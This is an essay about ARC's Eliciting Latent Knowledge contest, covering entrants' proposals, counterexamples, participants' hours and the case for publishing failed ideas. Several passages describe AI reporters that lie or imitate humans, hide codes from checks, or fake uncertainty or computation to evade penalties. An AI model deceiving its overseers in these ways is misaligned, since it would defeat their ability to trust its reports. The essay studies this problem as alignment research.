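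The submission reduced the vault to two facts. The Observable is true if something that looks like a diamond is present, and the Secret is true if that object is a fake. The correct answer to "is there a diamond?" is "yes" only when the Observable is true and the Secret is false. The AI can see both facts, but the human can see only the Observable. Since the training data contain only what a human can see, the AI cannot learn from them how to use the Secret correctly. The entrant concluded that ELK was unsolvable unless ARC relaxed some of its assumptions.

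One reader replied that the simplification had removed what might make the problem solvable. In the original problem, people understand simple sequences of actions, and a method might extend what the AI learns from those sequences to complex ones. The reader argued that two true-or-false values have too little structure for that.

A second reader took the definitions literally and found contradictions. The submission said the AI's inner workings were unknown, but its definitions seemed to specify what the AI would do. It also discussed the case where all states were equally likely, which seemed to overlook ARC's focus on the worst case. throwaway8238 explained that the definitions described only what the AI could read and write. An honest AI, one that imitated a human, and one that was honest roughly 99% of the time would all fit them. The submission had mentioned probabilities only to dismiss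 them.

The reader and the entrant then found that they agreed on the main point, that a solution would need extra assumptions. The reader had thought this obvious and had looked for the best assumptions. The entrant had meant it to be the conclusion, and admitted that the submission could have stated it more prominently. A commenter under ARC's results post made a similar objection in two sentences, arguing that many models fit the same data, so a solution must rely on some structure, which it cannot do if it has to work for every model.

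throwaway8238 also misread the contest's terms, believing that entrants could assume nothing about the loss function. ARC had invited them to design one, and had suggested including a term that depends on the model's internal structure. The toy problem therefore showed only what ARC had said at the outset, that training on labels alone does not favour honesty. The submission contained no complete training strategy, so ARC had little to find a counterexample to. The closest it came was a suggestion to corrupt the hardware's calculations during training, and the entrant was unsure whether that was useful.

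A third reader thought ARC's short reply was what one would expect for an intelligent entry that did not look promising, and compared the entrant to a job applicant who reaches the final round and takes rejection as proof of incompetence. throwaway8238 agreed that, because ARC had hundreds of submissions to handle, a lack of detailed feedback was "a weak signal, if a signal at all". That is a fair conclusion, since ARC had warned that it might not have time even for short verdicts.

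After reading the results, throwaway8238 proposed a version that, unlike the original submission, included a mechanism a breaker could attack. Developers would corrupt a few of the predictor's activations, which should make an honest reporter less certain. A reporter that did not react would probably be imitating a human or lying. A breaker could reply that a human simulator might detect the corruption and pretend to be uncertain, much as in ARC's counterexample to "what if" changes.

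### What made a post useful to others

Another entrant posted an idea similar to Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's under the Alignment Research Center's results post. All messages from the predictor to the part of the AI that acts would pass through a random chain of reporters, making hidden codes harder to maintain. The entrant recognised that a code might still survive and required developers to remove any reporter that stopped using human concepts, but did not explain how they would detect this. Krakovna and her colleagues, by contrast, named particular penalties, so a reader can work out when each one fails.

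It also helped when authors supplied their own counterexamples. One commenter suggested training a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, and translating each predictor's activations into those of the one before it. People would then need a reporter only for the weakest. They pointed out that this might fail if a little extra computation suddenly made a predictor much more capable, and suggested that P.'s use of Bayes' rule might help.

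One entrant who had not won posted a proposal in case it sparked other ideas. The proposal was to deliberately train a human simulator, then penalise the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation. The post included no counterexample from ARC, so readers had to look for one themselves. ARC's published work suggests that a dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by doing pointless extra calculation, so that the amounts no longer matched.

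Thomas assumed that honest reporters would be rarer than dishonest ones, and proposed training many reporters, giving them random inputs and looking for honest ones among the outliers. After the contest, Thomas asked whether any proposal of this kind had been good. After receiving a reply, Thomas reasoned that each clue would provide almost no evidence and that nobody could combine enough of them, and called the approach "an interesting dead end".

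An idea could be useful without being a complete proposal. David Dalrymple, who had won a retroactive prize of $5,000, suggested giving 25% of it to Scott Viteri because he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to think of his idea without an earlier comment by Viteri. He explained this in a comment under the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the first-round winners.

Dalrymple based the figure on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could join. If Viteri joins first, his comment adds nothing, because it produces no proposal on its own. If he joins second, the comment adds half the value, because Dalrymple would have had half the chance of success without it. The average is one quarter, or $1,250. Dalrymple believed that ARC had made the transfer. Viteri also won $10,000 for a proposal of his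 own.

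## What participants learned, and the case for sharing failed proposals

In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asked people who tried the contest to report how long they had spent, how far they had got and what it had been like. He warned that most would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules. He still thought it worthwhile, because he found it easier to ask good questions about a problem when trying to solve it himself.

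### Hours and results

Seven people described their experience or their plans in the comments under *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*.

| Person | Background | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Almost no formal technical education, but many conversations about AI safety, some with Paul Christiano | 20 to 30 hours | Proposals worth $15,000, which he could not accept |
| Ben West | Manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, with some machine learning but no technical safety research | About a week | A proposal that survived some listed counterexamples but fell to a very similar one |
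| Rohin Shah | Long experience of computer science and alignment | About 5 hours on the document, then 1 hour | A rough proposal and a counterexample to it |
| Ajeya Cotra | Co-author of the ELK document, with a computer science degree | About 100 hours co-writing the document, and under 30 minutes on the idea | The start of an idea, never finished |
| Chris Maloof | Software engineer for about 15 years | 8 hours, with a plan to reach 20 | None posted |
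| hrosspet | Machine-learning engineer for about 7 years | 2 hours | Two ideas, which hrosspet was reluctant to submit |
| Jeremy | Not given | Not given | Followed Karnofsky's summary but struggled with the counterexamples |

After his first 10 to 15 hours, Karnofsky had sent ARC a batch of rough ideas and did not think he was clearly on course for a prize. His main reason for trying was to learn what made the problem hard, and he expected to learn that even if he failed. He then spent roughly another 10 to 15 hours on it. His proposals met the standard for a prize, but none excited him as progress on alignment.

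West had given himself about a one-in-three chance of getting as far as he did. He felt that most of what he learned about being a junior safety researcher came in the first three days, and he was unsure whether the last day or two had been worth it. In a later discussion on the EA Forum, a participant suggested that people who recruit for the field should spend only half of such a week on ELK and the other half asking researchers whether ELK helps at all.

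Cotra's figures are partly a forecast. She guessed that someone like her, starting with the finished document, would need about 10 hours to read it and find an idea, and another 10 to turn the idea into an algorithm with a counterexample. She put the chance of winning $5,000 at about 50%. That averages 40 hours of work per prize, or $125 an hour, excluding the chance of a larger award. But she had talked to Christiano a great deal, which she called an unfair advantage.

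Shah did not feel that he had used much of his background in the hour it took him to find his proposal, which involved predicting what imaginary sensors would show. But he had relied on it heavily to understand the document and find the counterexample. Newcomers had trouble with the same two things. Maloof found the first part easy to understand and much of the rest difficult. Jeremy had felt for the first time that he might be able to contribute to alignment, until the unfamiliar terms in the counterexamples overwhelmed him. He proposed a class of a couple of hours over Zoom, but a reader directed him to online discussion groups instead.

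hrosspet found two strategies so quickly that they seemed too easy, and took this as a sign of having misunderstood the problem. hrosspet did not want to waste ARC's time with them. One reader answered that even ideas that trivially failed would show ARC what its document had not clearly ruled out. Cotra suggested emailing a few bullet points, and Mark Xu of ARC confirmed that ARC wanted to hear them.

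Xu also offered a benchmark. He would consider someone a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if they had a technical background, had not worked on alignment before, and produced a decent proposal after roughly

- 10 hours with the ELK document,
- 10 hours thinking it over and clearing up confusions, and
- 10 hours trying to come up with a proposal.

Xu set the figure at 2 to 8 hours for someone who had already thought about alignment a good deal, and he expected many existing researchers to need less than one hour. He warned that success within the time suggests a person might be good at the work, but failure does not suggest that they would be bad at it. He posted the benchmark in the contest's first week, before most people had tried, so it reflected his expectations rather than contest results.

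These reports cannot show how much the contest taught people. Nobody tested what participants could do before and after, and there was no comparison group, so nobody knows whether West would have learned as much from three days of reading about another alignment problem. The people who gave up also rarely wrote about it. Of the four newcomers in the thread, only West came back with a result, although Karnofsky had told readers not to feel ashamed of giving up quickly. One exception was an unsuccessful entrant who wrote under the Alignment Research Center's first-round announcement about spending a lot of time in what seemed to be blind alleys. The entrant had at least learned a few basics of modern machine learning.

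### Newcomers' first ideas

The argument for publishing failed proposals starts from the claim that newcomers keep coming up with the same ones. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) used this claim to answer people who wanted to fund almost anyone willing to try alignment research. They compared this to venture capital, where a few successful bets pay for the rest. Wentworth replied that this works only if the bets differ from each other.

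Wentworth guessed, from the people he had met, that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another AI's internals or criticising its plans. People who know fewer of the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback or fixing problems as they appear. Those with a taste for theory tend to reinvent methods in which an AI infers what people want from how they behave, and Wentworth had started with one of these himself. He labelled the whole post subjective and tentative.

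ARC also saw convergence among the 197 ELK entries, which is firmer evidence because ARC could read the entries themselves. But the entrants had all read the same long document with the same worked examples, which probably pushed them in similar directions. Common ideas are also not always bad, since the most popular approach won the most prizes.

### What a published counterexample saves

Karnofsky gave a small example of how explaining a failure can help later readers. While reviewing a draft of the ELK document, he asked why some very basic steps it mentioned would not solve the problem. The authors had assumed that readers would see why. In their scenario, a trick that fools a person watching the video would also fool a person who knew what actions the AI had taken and had the best possible AI help. They added an explanation after he asked.

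West's experience shows how limited the saving can be. He had the list of counterexamples and designed a proposal to handle some of them, but a closely related one defeated it. In the comments under his post, Wentworth described a similar mistake, writing that newcomers often object that a particular failure is unlikely without considering what other failures it represents. For example, someone who knows only that a reporter can hide a message in its phrasing may not think of the other places where it could hide one. A counterexample is therefore more useful to the next person if its author explains why it works.

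Publishing one counterexample to a whole family of proposals also takes much less work than answering every entrant. In *Lessons from an ambitious alignment program*, the organiser of a five-week programme planned to promise feedback to only the first 50 applicants next time and send the rest a prepared line giving the general reason for rejection. A public counterexample takes little more effort than a prepared line, and people who never applied can read it.

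AI tools may increase the load on reviewers. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, an account of a machine-learning coding contest, reports that AI agents made experiments easier to run and helped more people take part, but also complicated review and the attribution of credit. OpenAI could check each record-breaking entry by rerunning it, but nobody can run an ELK proposal in ARC's worst case, so a person or an AI has to find the flaw by argument. If agents make such proposals easy to write, a public list of known failures would be a useful first filter.

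### Looking for holes in one's own plan

Wentworth had the impression, from what he called very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work. He thought people could shorten this a great deal by looking for problems with their own plans, and gave ARC's builder-breaker method as one way to do that. He added that it helps not to be too attached to the plan and to have a second or third approach.

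Wentworth's evidence came from about a dozen people he trained in the summer of 2022 through MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers. They argued in teams and practised attacking plans. They also spent two days learning to predict Wentworth's response to an idea, and another day doing the same for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment. Wentworth estimated that the programme had saved the median participant about three years, because their project ideas seemed about as good as those of a typical person three years further along.

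That is a huge effect for one summer, and the evidence for it is weak. Wentworth judged the participants' ideas himself after teaching them to anticipate his objections, so the ideas might have seemed better to him even if they were no better. The programme also combined several exercises, so its results don't show how much looking for holes helped by itself. One reader, Nicholas Kross, did report that predicting Wentworth's objections, along with a chance meeting with Yudkowsky, had turned him away from his bad ideas and towards studying the main problems in more depth.

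A published counterexample saves researchers from repeating work, but it may deprive students of useful practice if people learn mainly by finding flaws themselves. An author can serve both groups by describing the proposal in full before giving the counterexample, so that readers can stop and look for the flaw. ARC's original document mostly follows this order, presenting each strategy and then its counterexample.

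Another reason to publish the whole proposal is that other people may be able to build on it even if it is partly wrong. Shimi (2022) argued in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* that research usually advances this way, with people correcting flawed ideas, combining them or keeping only a small piece. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy did not at first predict observations as well as the older system it eventually replaced. Shimi disagreed with ELK's constraints, ARC's framing of the problem and every proposed solution. But he valued the discussion ELK prompted, because people had to solve the problem or explain why it was impossible or missed the point.

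Shimi's historical examples come from ideas that eventually proved productive, and he conceded that most odd new ideas would be "garbage". Researchers can't use the examples to predict which mistakes will be productive. But the examples do suggest that recording only the verdict on a proposal is inadequate, because a later reader may need a part of the proposal that had nothing to do with its failure.

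### Good ideas that a list of failures might bury

A public list of failures could also discourage people from pursuing ideas that would have succeeded. In the comments under Wentworth's post, moridinamael worried that researchers reject ideas because they might fail, when perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work. This would leave the field with many underdeveloped ideas, each abandoned at the first sign of trouble. Wentworth replied that powerful AI will certainly bring surprises, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice. In his view, the important question about a counterexample is how broad a class of failures it represents.

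Quintin Pope answered that people reason badly about such things without experiments. He thought rewarding an AI for making people smile was a terrible idea, but he had never seen a clear account of the mechanism that would guarantee its failure. Wentworth said nobody could offer proof either way in such a young field, and that most people should move on from an idea that looks unlikely to work and leave one or two to look more closely. This is reasonable advice about how to spend time, but it does not answer Pope's complaint that the judgments may be wrong. Publishing the reasons for a judgment gives someone a chance to notice if it is wrong.

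Radford Neal made a related objection. A newcomer might hear from a mentor that idea B "won't work because of Y", when the field needs someone to see that Y is mistaken. Neal thought people would find it easier to challenge a dismissal they had read in a paper than one from a mentor. Wentworth replied that he gave his trainees very little feedback on their ideas so that they would not defer to him, and that he preferred them to criticise plans with their peers. Neal's point supports publishing failures if the reasoning is published too. Because ARC had written down its counterexample, the entrant P. could dispute it under the results post, and this led to the discovery that Christiano had been looking at the wrong submission.

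Jan Kulveit suspected that too many people had learned to imitate Yudkowsky's objections, and that a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts had harmed alignment research. Wentworth said his trainees kept his views separate from their own. When he disagreed with a trainee, they sometimes replied that their mental model of him had predicted it. He admitted that this was not quite direct evidence. Even a well-argued list of failures could have the effect Kulveit feared if all its readers come to see the problem in the same terms. A former entrant who later reviewed ELK on LessWrong had some sympathy for the view that ELK had reduced independent thinking.

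Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected to the word "bad". He thought that using AI to help align AI was a reasonable direction, although nobody yet knew how to make it work. He faulted newcomers' suggestions for being "entire research topics unto themselves" rather than solutions. A counterexample can rule out a particular training method but not a whole research topic. Wentworth's own post did not explain why the ideas on his list fail. When a reader asked, another pointed to a series in which Wentworth had given rough criticisms of a few of them.

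### Doubts about the worst case

The reviewer sympathetic to independent thinking also questioned ARC's habit of rejecting a proposal because of one possible failure. To the reviewer, it seemed more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster. The reviewer wanted ARC to discuss cases of medium difficulty and to say what would make it give up on the worst case, such as expecting human-level AI within two years and still having no solution.

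Karnofsky had defended the standard as a way to avoid fake progress. Alignment theory has no natural test of whether an insight matters, so a researcher can spend years writing down ideas that only seem important. Under ARC's standard, researchers can expect a definite result each day, even if it is only a rejected idea. Xu was also committed to the standard. In the comments under ARC's results post, he said ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a fundamental reason the original could not be solved.

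Karnofsky explains why the standard is useful to researchers, but that does not make the resulting list of failures a guide to practice. An engineer who read only that compressing the predictor's state "fails" would learn less than one who read that it fails if an ideal code can be approximated with little computation, because the second engineer could investigate whether that condition holds in a real system.

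A harsher critic on LessWrong dismissed the exercise as "ELK shaving", a pun on yak shaving, which means doing an endless series of small tasks before the real one. The critic argued that the long document let people have subtle discussions and feel they were making progress, while a sufficiently smart AI could get around any clever constraint. A respondent pointed out that much of the document's length came from simple strategies and the reasons they fail, and that the causal diagrams were only illustrations. That answers the complaint about complexity, but a longer list of failures cannot settle the critic's doubt that the work would matter in the end.

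### Later verdicts

People who looked back on ELK praised it more for the attention it attracted than for the solutions it produced. When LessWrong later promoted another of ARC's posts, the curator guessed that the challenge had taken hundreds of hours and perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars. The curator knew of no entry that people had considered incredibly promising, except perhaps ideas ARC already had.

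In LessWrong's review of posts from 2021, one reviewer called the ELK document one of the year's most important for the growth of the field. The reviewer said it had focused many people on the same problem at once and given them a better sense of how quickly such research moves. Another reviewer praised it as a model of how to present a concrete problem, but admitted giving up after a few pages.

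The former entrant gave the most detailed account, writing in a review that most of the value came from watching ARC propose strategies and break them. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. People held weekend retreats on it and discussed their ideas over meals in Berkeley. Many of them were confused about what the problem was for and asked whether solving ELK would solve alignment or where the predictor was supposed to come from. The reviewer also invited a friend to Berkeley to work on ELK, and the friend stayed to learn technical safety research and later joined Anthropic, an AI company. The reviewer guessed that ELK had sped this up considerably, but was unsure whether or when the friend would otherwise have come.
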